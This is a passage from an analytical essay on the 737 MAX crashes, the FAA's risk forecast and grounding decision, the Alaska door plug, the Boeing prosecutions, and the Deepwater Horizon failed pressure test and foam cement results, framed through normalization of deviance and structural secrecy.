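The crew treated it as an airspeed problem, as it had been described in the log. About a minute after takeoff, the captain asked for the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer had trouble finding the checklist and did not start reading it until more than three and a half minutes later. By then MCAS was about to start its longest run of activations. Over the next five minutes it pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and each time the pilots used the trim switches to bring it back up.

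Then the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer made shorter corrections, which did not fully counter MCAS. In less than a minute the stabilizer moved from 5.4 units to 0.3, close to the nose-down limit at zero, while the first officer pulled on the column with up to 93 pounds of force. The aircraft hit the sea about 11 minutes after takeoff, and everyone aboard died.

The crew did not recognize a runaway stabilizer, and MCAS kept operating until the recording stopped. They never learned that the stall warning had gone on for the whole of the previous night's flight without a stall, or that switching off the trim motor had made the aircraft controllable. A full log entry would have included both facts, though the crew may not have studied the log closely enough to benefit. A full entry might also have kept the aircraft on the ground, since an engineer would have found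 it harder to blame uncommanded nose-down trim on a dirty connector.

### What a working alert could have done

A working alert would probably not have saved flight 610 once it was in the air. It would have shown the crew that the AoA sensors disagreed, and KNKT is right that they were missing useful information. Boeing told the House committee that the alert would help crews understand the effects of an undetected sensor failure. But the alert's procedure only listed possible errors in airspeed and altitude, which both Lion Air crews could already see, and did not include switching off the trim motor. The first officer of flight 610 was already struggling to find one checklist, and another message might have slowed him down.

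There is a much stronger case that the alert would have helped maintenance on the ground. The crew of flight 043 logged the two disagree messages and the warning light, so they would probably have logged a third message too. Boeing's repair manual has a procedure for an AoA disagreement that includes measuring the angle of the vane, while the procedures for the faults the crew did report only called for looking at the vane. KNKT concluded that only the repair tasks for an AoA disagreement could have fixed the aircraft that night.

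Even with a working alert, several things could have gone wrong. The manual would have sent the engineer in Jakarta to the same test that the engineer in Denpasar had called satisfactory a few hours earlier. The Jakarta engineer might have trusted that result or done the test just as loosely. Lion Air would also have had to find another sensor or cancel a flight due to leave at 5:45 a.m. KNKT listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*), and a working alert would have removed only one of them. Still, a 21-degree error is large and a careful measurement should have found it, so the alert would have given Lion Air a good chance of catching the bad sensor, though far from a guarantee.

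Boeing's reasons for calling the alert non-critical were almost entirely about which instruments pilots fly by and whether the message tells them to do anything. Boeing was mostly right on those points. But a warning can also help the mechanic who reads about it after landing, and Boeing's published reasoning does not cover that use.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure has also been inconsistent about whether the alert was a safety issue. In its 2020 report, it listed three missed chances to find the bad sensor, at Xtra, in Denpasar and through the alert, and called the alert the most important. In a November 2021 letter, it said it had raised the matter "not because we believed it was a safety issue" but because it showed lax oversight. The earlier position fits the evidence from flight 043 better.

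Boeing's safety board reviewed the question again in December 2018, after the crash, and reached the same conclusion. An FAA board agreed in February 2019 that the missing alert was not an unsafe condition. Pilots had by then received a hint of the defect in a Boeing bulletin of 6 November 2018, eight days after the crash. It listed the alert among the signs of a bad sensor, but added in brackets "if the AOA indicator option is installed".

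## Boeing 737 MAX: the decision to keep flying after the first crash

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA decided that MCAS needed a redesign but let airlines keep flying the 737 MAX while Boeing did the work. It expected the new software by July 2019. The second crash came in March of that year. FAA staff had put their estimate of the risk in writing, and that record shows why waiting looked acceptable and where the estimate was weak.

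### What the FAA told pilots

On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, an order that airlines must carry out at once. The FAA warned that a single false high angle-of-attack reading could push the nose down repeatedly, possibly into the ground. Pilots had to follow the runaway stabilizer checklist if they saw the trim moving by itself along with any of nine signs, such as a shaking control column.

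The FAA mentioned neither MCAS nor Lion Air in its directive. According to newspaper reporting cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, an FAA manager had the only reference to MCAS removed at the last minute. Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused crews in an emergency. But Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that pilots needed training on MCAS and needed to know how it used the sensor, because its failure looked different from an ordinary runaway stabilizer. Dickson's argument makes sense for a pilot who is already struggling to control the aircraft, but most pilots would have read the directive on the ground, with time to learn a new name.

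Boeing described MCAS to its customers three days later, after many had asked for information. On 27 November its officials met the American Airlines pilots' union and said a software fix might take "six weeks-ish". One official denied that a single fault could make MCAS fail, arguing that the trained pilot was part of the system. The FAA's risk analysis relied on the same idea.

### The TARAM forecast

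The Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) is the FAA's way of estimating how many accidents a known defect will cause if nobody fixes it. The FAA completed its MCAS analysis on 3 December 2018, according to FlightGlobal. It used these assumptions:

- The fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft.
- One crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to an unwanted MCAS activation, even with the directive.
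- Each such failure would kill everyone aboard, plus five people on the ground for every 100 on the aircraft.

The FAA forecast 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet (Marco News, *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes*, 2019) and more than 2,900 deaths. Sources differ on the length of that life. The House committee gives 30 years, Marco News about 45, and ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* a range of 30 to 45. The forecast is equivalent to about one fatal crash every two years over 30 years, or one every three years over 45.

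At a rough guess of five flights a day each, 4,800 aircraft would make about 263 million flights in 30 years, so the forecast means one crash per 17 million flights. That low rate covers only crashes from one defect, which Boeing could remove with new software. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents.

The FAA's estimate of 15.4 crashes depends almost entirely on its assumption that one in 100 unwanted activations would cause a crash. At that rate, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 activations, or one for every 94 years of service by a single aircraft. If deliveries were steady, the fleet had accumulated about 180 years of service by the time of the Lion Air crash, so about two activations would be expected. Two are known, on flights 043 and 610, both caused by the same bad sensor. The FAA's implied rate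 of sensor trouble therefore looks plausible, though two events are a very small sample, and the FAA may have derived its rate from them.

The assumption about pilots looks much worse. One of those two crews had lost the aircraft, and one of Boeing's two test pilots had reacted too slowly in the simulator in 2012. The directive should have improved the odds, since the Lion Air crews had no warning like it. But cutting the failure rate from one in two to one in 100 is a lot to expect from a written notice, and the House staff call the assumption a gross overestimate of pilots' ability.

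In December the FAA had to decide whether to accept the risk for about eight more months. The lifetime total of 15 crashes somewhat misrepresents that choice, because the FAA never intended to leave MCAS unchanged for 30 years. The table shows how the eight-month risk changes with the share of crews who fail. It uses the 30-year fleet life, five flights a day, and an average of 400 aircraft in service before the fix.

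| Crews who fail | Crashes per year, full fleet | Flights per crash | Chance of a crash before the July 2019 fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the FAA's assumption) | 0.5 | 17 million | 3% |
| 10% | 5 | 1.7 million | 25% |
| 50% | 26 | 340,000 | 76% |

Waiting might look tolerable at 1 percent, although the expected toll would still be about five deaths. It is very hard to defend at 10 percent, and the FAA had no good evidence for choosing the lower figure over the higher one.

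This was partly a problem with the method. In 2022, the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* identified gaps in the TARAM process. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes very precise outputs that rested on subjective judgements instead of data. A figure like 15.4 looks far more certain than it can be when it depends on a guess about pilots.

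### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 and the grounding

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes. On 30 January 2019 it proposed Level A training for the revised MCAS, meaning pilots would only have to read about it. Boeing wrote that the MCAS differences between the 737 NG and the MAX did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". The FAA replied on 1 March that it doubted whether the change qualified for Level A, but agreed to evaluate the proposal in simulators on 13 March.

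Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March and crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard. A false AoA reading had again set off MCAS. The FAA had counted on pilots following the checklist required by its directive. According to the interim report that Ethiopia's accident investigators published a year later, the crew carried out the checklist's central step, switching off the electric trim motor, but could not move the stabilizer by hand. They later turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

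The FAA did not ground the MAX at first. On 11 March it told other countries' regulators that it had no data from which to draw conclusions. By the next day China, Australia, Britain, Germany and several others had grounded the aircraft. That evening Dan Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said the agency's review had found "no systemic performance issues".

On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed FAA officials the overlaid tracks of the two accident flights, which were very similar. Investigators had also recovered a part from the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were up, as they must be for MCAS to operate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, went to Elwell and told him to ground the fleet. The order came at 3 p.m., on the day the FAA had planned to start its simulator tests.

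When a second new MAX crashed within minutes of takeoff, the FAA already knew that the plane had a dangerous defect and that pilots were the only protection against it. A regulator needs evidence before it grounds hundreds of aircraft, and early crash reports are often wrong, but it would have been safer to ground the fleet until investigators ruled out MCAS. The FAA instead waited for proof of a link, much as managers had asked Thiokol's engineers to prove that the Challenger launch was unsafe.

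### A calculated risk, badly calculated

The FAA's main defence is that it acted immediately after the Lion Air crash. In written answers in the U.S. House of Representatives hearing record, it said it issued the directive and decided on a redesign before preparing the TARAM analysis. Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’* quotes an FAA representative as saying that an unsafe condition had obviously existed, and that the analysis helped the agency choose what to do about it. The representative added that such studies often overstate the danger, which may be true in general, but the most important assumption in this one was optimistic.

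Dickson gave another reason at a December 2019 hearing, saying the FAA had not really known the root cause of the first crash. He later wrote that after the Lion Air accident the FAA knew a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. His written answer fits the November directive much better.

The decision to keep flying was mostly an explicit acceptance of risk, so normalization of deviance is the wrong term for it. The FAA called the MCAS fault unsafe, estimated the danger and set a deadline for removing it, whereas NASA came to treat O-ring erosion as expected behaviour. There was also no long run of harmless failures to make anyone comfortable, since the second known activation had ended in the Lion Air crash.

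Some of the reasoning does resemble NASA's. In February 2019 Bahrami and other FAA officials briefed two committee chairmen and described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off", though the FAA's own forecast implied more crashes until Boeing changed the software. Thiokol had also treated the O-ring damage of January 1985 as a one-off, blaming it on freak weather.

It is also unclear who accepted the risk. FAA staff presented the analysis to a review board near Seattle three times between November and February, with a Boeing safety representative watching. On 13 February an FAA manager and Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX signed a schedule for the fix. Bahrami told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis, but agreed that the FAA had decided the changes could wait. The FAA refused to tell the committee who else had known. If senior officials never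 saw the forecast, this is another case of structural secrecy. Passengers could not weigh the risk for themselves, because neither Boeing nor the FAA had published the forecast.

### The door plug

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to push the nose down only once for each high reading. Those changes removed the fault behind both crashes, but they were not evidence of whether Boeing had become better at acting on warnings.

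On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills the space where some versions of the aircraft have an emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Boeing's workers had opened the plug at the factory in Renton, Washington, so that others could repair rivets, but nobody recorded the work. Without a record, no inspector knew to check that the bolts had gone back in. In its final report in 2025, the board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its process for removing parts. It also faulted the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct repeated violations of that process.

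People had warned about Boeing's Renton factory for years. Edward Pierson, a senior manager there, told Boeing's leaders in 2018 that the push to build aircraft faster was exhausting workers and causing mistakes. He did not claim to know of a production fault that had contributed to either crash. Boeing kept building 52 aircraft a month until April 2019, when it cut the rate to 42. In early 2020 it found debris such as rags and tools in about half of the roughly 400 stored MAX aircraft it inspected.

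The door plug failure is closer to normalization of deviance than the FAA's decision was. Boeing had a written rule, workers broke it repeatedly, and most of the violations presumably did no visible harm. The failure may fit Snook's "practical drift" even better, because the board found that Boeing had failed to stop the violations but did not find that anyone had judged them acceptable.

### The prosecutions

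In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid a settlement and improved its compliance with anti-fraud laws. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, who had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. A federal jury acquitted him in March 2022. The verdict covered only his conduct, so it does not settle whether Boeing as a whole kept the FAA properly informed.

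Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the victims' families, notes in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the door plug blew out two days before Boeing's agreement with the Justice Department was due to expire. In May 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had broken it. Cassell treats the blowout as evidence of this, although the agreement was mainly about fraud rather than assembly work.

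Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. According to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026), prosecutors returned in May 2025 with a new deal and asked O'Connor to drop the charge, arguing that a jury might acquit the company. Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion, which Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) breaks down into $444.5 million for victims' families, a $243.6 million fine and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality programs.

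O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He wrote that the deal did not provide the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but that he had no authority to block it. The Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026 and refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Shareholders had also sued, accusing Boeing of overstating its commitment to safety before the blowout. They lost their class-action status in July (Reuters, *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout*, 2026).

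The FAA's enforcement record is better evidence of whether Boeing had become safer than these rulings, none of which decided that question. In September 2025, the agency proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included actions tied to the blowout and interference with the independence of safety officials, according to Reuters. Boeing had known about similar pressure on its authorized representatives since at least 2016, when 39 percent of them reported experiencing it in a company survey. If the FAA's allegation is right, Boeing had still not fixed the problem after two fatal crashes and a criminal charge.

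## Deepwater Horizon: the well and the failed pressure test

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded aboard the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig floating above it. Eleven people died, and the well released about 4 million barrels of oil into the sea. Earlier that evening, the crew had run a test to check whether the well was sealed. The pressure readings showed a leak, but the crew decided that the well had passed. They had a direct measurement of the problem, unlike the FAA, which had to guess how pilots would react to an MCAS fault.

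BP designed the well. Its main contractors were Transocean, which owned the rig and supplied the drilling crew, and Halliburton, which supplied the cement. The most detailed account is the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. Several of the men who ran the test died in the explosion, and BP's two supervisors on the rig declined to speak to the commission's investigators. Much of what we know about their reasoning therefore comes from BP's notes from its own interviews.

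### How a crew holds back a well

Oil and gas in deep rock are under very high pressure. While drilling, the crew keeps the well full of "mud", a dense fluid whose weight pushes back. If the mud is too light, oil and gas flow into the well, which drillers call a kick, and if it is too heavy, it cracks the rock and drains away. Seawater weighs 8.6 pounds per gallon, but at the bottom of Macondo the crew needed mud weighing about 14.0, and mud heavier than about 14.5 would have cracked the rock.

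The crew also lines the hole with steel pipe, called casing, and pumps cement down through it. The cement flows out of the bottom and up into the gap between the pipe and the rock. Some of it stays inside the lowest stretch of pipe, the "shoe track". Once the cement sets, it should block both routes to the surface, outside the casing and inside it.

The last defence is the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seafloor. At Macondo it sat about 5,000 feet below the rig, connected to it by a wide pipe called the riser. The crew can close the preventer around the drill pipe, or cut through the pipe and seal the well completely. But the valves take 40 seconds or more to close, and ten barrels of gas at 5,000 feet can expand to more than 1,000 at the surface. Any gas that gets past the preventer before it closes will keep rising toward the rig.

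### Casing, centralizers and cement

The crew lost mud into cracked rock eight times between February and April, at a cost of more than $13 million. The last loss, on 9 April, was in the reservoir. BP stopped drilling more than 1,000 feet short of its target because the rock could not take the pressure of drilling deeper. The decision was cautious, but it left BP with a fragile section of rock to cement.

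BP had to choose between two kinds of casing, a "long string" and a "liner". A long string is one continuous pipe from the seafloor to the bottom of the well. A liner is a shorter pipe that hangs from the casing above it, and it is easier to cement. BP's engineers considered switching to a liner, but Halliburton's computer models kept producing unreliable results. One predicted a pressure lower than the weight of the mud already in the well. On 14 April the engineers corrected the inputs and concluded that they could cement a long string after all. The long string matched the original design, avoided a pressure problem that had destroyed another BP well in 1999, and would save $7 million to $10 million later. Senior managers approved a document that described the long string as "the best economic case" and also discussed the risk that the cement might not act as a barrier.

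BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, said the well design was unlikely to have contributed, because the oil came up through the bottom of the casing (*BP Inquiry Says Multiple Failures Caused Explosion*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2010). The National Commission agrees about the route, but argues that the long string made a good cement job harder, which Hayward's point does not address. According to the Commission, the cement had to travel past more mud-coated pipe, and the crew could not rotate the casing to spread the cement evenly.

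Centralizers are springy devices that hold the casing in the middle of the hole. If the casing lies against the wall, cement flows up the wider gap and leaves a channel of mud in the narrower one. BP had six centralizers on hand, and Halliburton's engineer recommended 21. Gregg Walz, who led BP's drilling engineers, had 15 more flown to the rig on 16 April. John Guide, who ran BP's team for the well, objected that they were the wrong type and would take ten hours to fit, and Walz gave way. Another engineer, Brett Cocales, wrote that day, "who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine", and added that he would rather repair the cement later than get the casing stuck on the way down.

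BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) found that the new centralizers had been the right type after all, and concluded that leaving them out probably made no difference because the oil came up inside the casing. That is plausible, but nobody knew it at the time of the decision.

The next anomaly came from the float collar, a set of one-way valves near the bottom of the casing. A tube holds the valves open while the casing goes down, and the crew then pumps mud to push the tube out and let the valves close. This should have taken roughly 500 to 700 pounds per square inch (psi). On 19 April the crew tried nine times and reached 3,142 psi before mud began to flow. Keeping it flowing then took 340 psi, well below the 570 psi that a model had predicted. Both readings suggested that something other than the tube might have given way. BP's staff discussed the low pressure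 and concluded that the gauge was broken.

BP used a small volume of cement and pumped it slowly because it was afraid of cracking the rock again. Before cementing, operators like to circulate enough mud to bring the fluid at the bottom of the well up to the rig, which cleans the hole and shows whether gas is getting in. BP circulated about an eighth of that amount. It also used a cement foamed with nitrogen, although the mixture had been unstable in some of Halliburton's own tests.

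The crew got back as much mud as it pumped in, and BP took this as a sign that the cement job had gone well. But this shows only that the cement did not leak into the rock, not whether it is in the right place or has mixed with mud. BP had contractors on the rig who could have run a cement evaluation log, which examines the cement with acoustic instruments. BP's plan called for the log only if mud went missing, so the company sent the contractors home on the morning of 20 April. The log might have found gaps in the cement outside the casing. It could not have examined the shoe track, where the instruments do not fit, and it works best after the cement has hardened for two days. Cancelling the log therefore mattered less than it might seem, but it left only one test to find any leak.

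### The plan to leave the well

Another rig would complete the well later, so the Deepwater Horizon's crew had to leave it sealed, a step called temporary abandonment. BP's engineers had not written a procedure for this by 12 April, when a BP supervisor on the rig complained that "we are in the dark". They then changed the procedure at least four times in nine days.

BP first planned to start by installing a lockdown sleeve, a device that holds the top of the casing in place, but later moved this step to the end. Setting the sleeve required hanging a long, heavy length of pipe beneath it, so the final cement plug had to go unusually deep, 3,300 feet below the seafloor. BP also decided to set the plug in seawater, which meant the crew would first have to replace the mud with seawater down to 8,367 feet below sea level. By a rough calculation, this reduced the pressure at the bottom of the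 well by about 2,350 psi, enough to let the reservoir flow if the cement was bad.

One engineer emailed his colleagues to ask whether anyone had "issues" with the deep plug, and one replied, "Seems ok to me." Guide later said the team never discussed the risk of setting the plug so deep. The National Commission found no sign of a formal risk analysis for any of these changes. It lists safer options BP could have used, such as placing extra plugs lower down or closing the blowout preventer before removing the mud.

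Most of these decisions are defensible individually, partly because a later step seemed to guard against the risk. Cocales thought a bad cement job would mean a repair. That was reasonable as long as somebody found the fault before the crew removed the mud, and by the afternoon of 20 April only one test could find it.

### The negative pressure test

A negative pressure test lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether its seals hold back oil and gas. The crew had successfully tested the well under raised pressure that morning, but that test could not check the cement at the bottom.

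To set up the negative test, the crew pumped seawater down the drill pipe to push the mud above the blowout preventer, with a "spacer" fluid separating the seawater from the mud. BP made the spacer from leftover material meant for plugging cracks in rock. BP reasoned that waste rules would let it dump the material overboard, instead of returning it to shore, once it had been through the well. BP used 454 barrels, more than twice the usual amount, and the commission found no evidence that anyone in the industry had tried such a spacer before. The spacer was nearly twice as dense as seawater, so it could sink back below the preventer, and it could clog narrow pipes.

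The crew then closed a rubber ring in the preventer around the drill pipe, to cut off the weight of the fluid in the riser. Two pipes now ran from the rig to the space below the ring: the drill pipe and a narrower one called the kill line. Since both opened into the same space, their pressures should have moved together. In a sealed well, the crew could let out a few barrels of water, watch the pressure fall to zero, close the valve and see it stay there. These were the readings, as the commission reconstructs them:

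- **4:53 p.m.:** The drill pipe read 2,325 psi, about 700 more than it should have. Nobody seems to have worked out the expected figure.
- **4:55 p.m.:** The crew set both pipes to 1,250 psi and connected them. The drill pipe rose to 1,400 and the kill line fell to 645.
- **4:58 p.m.:** The crew could not bleed the drill pipe below 260 psi. When they closed it, the pressure climbed to 1,262.
- **5:10 p.m.:** Fluid was leaking down past the rubber ring. The crew tightened the ring and topped up the riser, and the level held steady.
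- **5:26 p.m.:** The drill pipe fell to zero but released about 15 barrels, when three to five would have been normal. Closed again, it reached 773 psi before the crew bled it off.
- **5:53 p.m.:** The crew bled the pressure to almost zero through the kill line. Over the next half hour or so, the drill pipe rose to 1,400 psi.

The last reading worried BP's two supervisors, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine. According to BP's witnesses, Jason Anderson, an experienced Transocean supervisor, told them it was due to a "bladder effect". On this theory, heavy fluid in the riser was pressing down on the rubber ring and squeezing the water below it. "Bob and Don, this happens all the time," he reportedly said. The driller, Dewey Revette, said he had seen it too. Transocean disputes this account, and Anderson and Revette both died in the explosion.

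Vidrine asked for a second test on the kill line, which BP had named in its permit application. Less than a barrel came out, and the line showed no flow or pressure for 30 minutes. The pressure on the drill pipe was still 1,400 psi. The table compares the possible explanations.

| Explanation | Drill pipe after bleeding | Kill line | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed well | Stays at zero | Stays at zero | No, the pressure kept returning |
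| Leaking rubber ring | Rises until the crew stops the leak | Same as the drill pipe | Only for the readings before 5:10 |
| "Bladder effect" | Stays at zero once the squeezed water escapes | Same as the drill pipe | No |
| Failed cement | Rises every time | Same, unless something blocks it | Yes, if the kill line was blocked |

Even if the bladder effect were real, it would not explain the readings. If the ring was squeezing the water beneath it, letting some water out should have relieved the pressure for good, and the pressure should have shown up on the kill line too. Every industry expert the commission consulted said no such effect exists. Later analysis found that 1,400 psi was about what the reservoir would have produced with no cement in the well.

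The men should also have given the drill pipe reading more weight than the kill line reading. Zero pressure on the kill line could mean a sealed well, a blocked pipe or a closed valve, but a sealed well could not explain 1,400 psi on the drill pipe. The crew had good reason to suspect a blockage, since it knew that fluid had leaked below the ring. Pumping the spacer out and repeating the test would have shown whether the well was sealed.

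Vidrine kept bringing up the 1,400 psi reading for so long that the crew found it "humorous", but at about 8 p.m. the group accepted the test. Neither BP's supervisors nor the Transocean crew seem to have asked anyone on shore for advice. Shortly before 9 p.m., Vidrine did tell Mark Hafle, a BP engineer in Houston, that they had had problems with the test and had resolved them. Hafle could have looked up the pressures on his own screen. A week after the explosion, Kaluza was still calling the result "rock solid".

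BP and Transocean disagree about who was responsible. BP concluded that both companies had wrongly accepted the test, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP's investigation finds series of failures in Macondo blowout*. Transocean argues that its men were tradesmen who relied on BP to judge complicated results. The commission found that industry practice gives the final decision to the oil company's supervisor, but also that Transocean's crew had pushed for the wrong conclusion about the test. In a separate inquiry, the National Academies concluded that the decision to proceed despite the test results triggered the accident.

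### The missed inflow

The crew started pumping seawater into the riser at 8:02 p.m. By about 8:50 the remaining fluid was too light to hold back the reservoir, and oil and gas began to enter the well.

As seawater replaced heavier fluid, the pressure on the drill pipe should have kept falling. Instead, it started to rise at 9:01 and gained about 100 psi in seven minutes. The crew then stopped the pumps to check the returning fluid for oil, but the well kept flowing for about a minute longer than normal. The contractor monitoring the well looked at a video feed and saw no flow. Over the next six minutes, with the pumps still off, the pressure rose by another 250 psi, and nobody reacted.

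These signs are easier to see afterwards. BP enlarged and rotated the charts in its presentations so that viewers could follow them. The crew had also made the signs harder to see by moving fluid between tanks, running cranes and sending the returning fluid overboard, which bypassed several instruments.

The response at 9:30 is harder to excuse. Revette and Anderson noticed that the drill pipe and kill line pressures did not match, and they stopped the pumps to investigate. The drill pipe pressure rose 550 psi in five minutes. They bled some off, and it shot up again. With the pumps off, rising pressure meant that fluid was moving in the well, but apparently nobody checked for flow. Revette and Anderson had probably ruled out a kick because they believed the well had passed its test. Kicks are also rare at this stage. Only one of the 48 deepwater Gulf kicks in a 2001 study happened during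 abandonment.

Mud reached the rig floor just after 9:40 and shot up the derrick. Anderson closed the blowout preventer, but gas had already passed it. The crew sent the flow into a separator meant for small amounts of gas, and this quickly spread gas across the rig. Sending the flow overboard might have given them more time. The first explosion came at 9:49. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the explosion probably triggered the preventer's emergency system for cutting the pipe, but the system failed to seal the well. BP's investigators say that the crew missed the inflow for 40 minutes, and the board says almost an hour.

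### Cost and delay

BP was under schedule pressure. The rig cost about $1 million a day to run, the well was roughly $60 million over budget, and the rig was more than a month late for its next job. Many of BP's choices saved time or money, including using the long string, leaving out centralizers, cancelling the log and improvising the spacer.

But there is little evidence that anyone deliberately traded safety for money. Fred Bartlit, the commission's chief counsel, told a hearing in November 2010 that his team had not found a single person who had done so. The National Commission did find, however, that BP had no process for making sure that savings did not add to the overall risk, so its engineers could save money without asking how much danger they were adding. When they did compare costs and risks, they left out the risk of a blowout. Guide compared ten hours of work with the chance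 of snagging the casing, and Cocales compared stuck pipe with a cement repair.

BP did not always choose the cheaper or faster option. After a serious kick in March, it installed extra casing and proceeded more cautiously. In April, it stopped drilling early.

Cost explains the planning of the well better than it explains the handling of the pressure test. Calling Houston about the 1,400 psi would have cost nothing, but admitting that the cement had failed would have been expensive because a repair can take several days. That may have made the bladder effect a more appealing explanation. But no surviving witness says so, and Kaluza stood by the theory, which suggests that he really believed it.

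### A missing standard

Vaughan's term applies when people gradually relax a standard, but BP had barely set one for this test. The only instruction for it in the final procedure was to "conduct negative test", with no expected pressures or volumes, no definition of a pass and no instructions for a failure. An earlier draft had omitted the test, and Kaluza left it out of his briefing to the crew until Transocean's manager on the rig objected. Transocean did not train its crews to interpret the test. The industry had no standard procedure for it, and the regulator did not require one.

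Still, the men on the rig had their own rough standard. They kept trying to bring the pressure to zero, and they would not have argued about 1,400 psi if they had thought it was normal. They abandoned that standard in about two hours. According to the commission, they began by assuming the cement was good and kept testing and theorizing until the results seemed to agree. That is closer to a misdiagnosis than to normalization of deviance, which develops more slowly.

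Anderson's reported remark that the unexplained pressure "happens all the time" is the main reason for doubt. If he and Revette had seen such pressure in earlier tests, and those wells had caused no trouble, then part of the crew had normalized a warning sign long before Macondo. That would be a very clear example of treating past success as evidence of safety. But only BP's witnesses reported the remark, and the commission describes no earlier test with unexplained pressure.

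The way BP changed its plans is a better case for normalization. BP had a formal process for reviewing changes to a well's design and used it for the long string, but it changed the abandonment plan by email and conversation. Murry Sepulvado, a BP employee, told investigators that it was not unusual to receive changes that nobody had formally assessed for risk. If those changes should have gone through the formal process, BP's staff had become used to skipping it. But Walz said there was "no structured approval process" for them, so BP may never have set a standard here either.

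## Deepwater Horizon: what the companies and the regulator did not share

Before the blowout, people at three companies and a federal agency each held part of the evidence that the Macondo well was in danger. Nobody put it together. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits this better than it fits anything in the Boeing case. The information was spread out like this:

- BP, the operator, knew how fragile the rock was and how many compromises it had made in cementing the well. The National Commission found that it did not adequately explain those risks to Transocean.
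- Transocean, which owned the rig, had nearly suffered a blowout on another well four months earlier, in similar circumstances.
- Halliburton had tested the cement four times, with at least three bad results.
- The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal regulator, approved BP's permits and relied largely on what BP put in its applications.

The contracts left it unclear who should connect these facts. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP considered dividing responsibility for each risk and safety barrier between itself and its Gulf drilling contractors in May 2008, but never did.

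A duty to disclose would fix only the cases where a warning was lost because a company did not pass on what it knew. In other cases, the company sent the information but nobody read or understood it, or the information did not exist because nobody had done the analysis.

### Halliburton's foam tests

Halliburton mixed nitrogen bubbles into the cement to make it lighter, so it would put less pressure on the weak rock. The bubbles must stay small and evenly spread while the cement sets. If they merge or escape, the hardened cement may let oil and gas through.

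To check this, a laboratory foams a sample, lets it harden in a cylinder and weighs the top and bottom. At Macondo both should have weighed 14.5 pounds per gallon. The laboratory sometimes "conditioned" the cement first by stirring it before adding the foam. These are the results the National Commission obtained:

| Test (2010) | Conditioning | Top | Bottom | When BP received the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
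| 13 February | None | 16.8 | 17.6 | Not before the cement job |
| 17 February | 2 hours | 15.9 | 15.9 | 8 March |
| 13 April | 1.5 hours | 15.7 | 15.1 | Never |
| 18 April | 3 hours | 15.0 | 15.0 | 26 April, six days after the blowout |

The unfoamed mixture weighed about 16.7 pounds per gallon. The first sample was heavier than that, so it had probably kept no gas. By a rough calculation from the weights, the 17 February sample held only a third of the gas it should have, and the 18 April sample about three quarters.

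Halliburton argues that the cement passed the last test and that its staff ran the 13 April test incorrectly, but it refused to provide a witness who could explain either claim. Experts told the commission that three hours of conditioning had made a pass more likely, and several said laboratories should not condition the cement before this test. Chevron later ran nine tests for the commission, using the same ingredients from different batches, and could not produce a stable foam in any of them. The commission concluded that the cement was very likely unstable, although it could not say for certain why the seal failed.

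BP did have one of the failed results. Halliburton sent it on 8 March, six weeks before the blowout, and again on 1 April. But the laboratory reported densities as specific gravity, so BP's engineers would have seen a figure of about 1.91 for both the top and the bottom, with no pass mark beside it. The matching figures would look reassuring to anyone who didn't know that the target was about 1.74. A BP representative later said, "we didn't appreciate the importance of the foam stability tests." The specialist language was a barrier, but BP could have asked what the numbers meant.

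The other results did not reach BP in time. On 17 April Jesse Gagliano, Halliburton's cementing engineer, sent BP two laboratory reports that left out the foam test finished two days earlier. The commission calls Halliburton's reporting selective, but it could not establish whether the people responsible knew about the bad results or thought they were harmless. Halliburton itself may not have read the last result. According to its computer log, the test was finished on the afternoon of 19 April, a few hours before the cement job began, but the company has produced no evidence that an engineer looked at the result.

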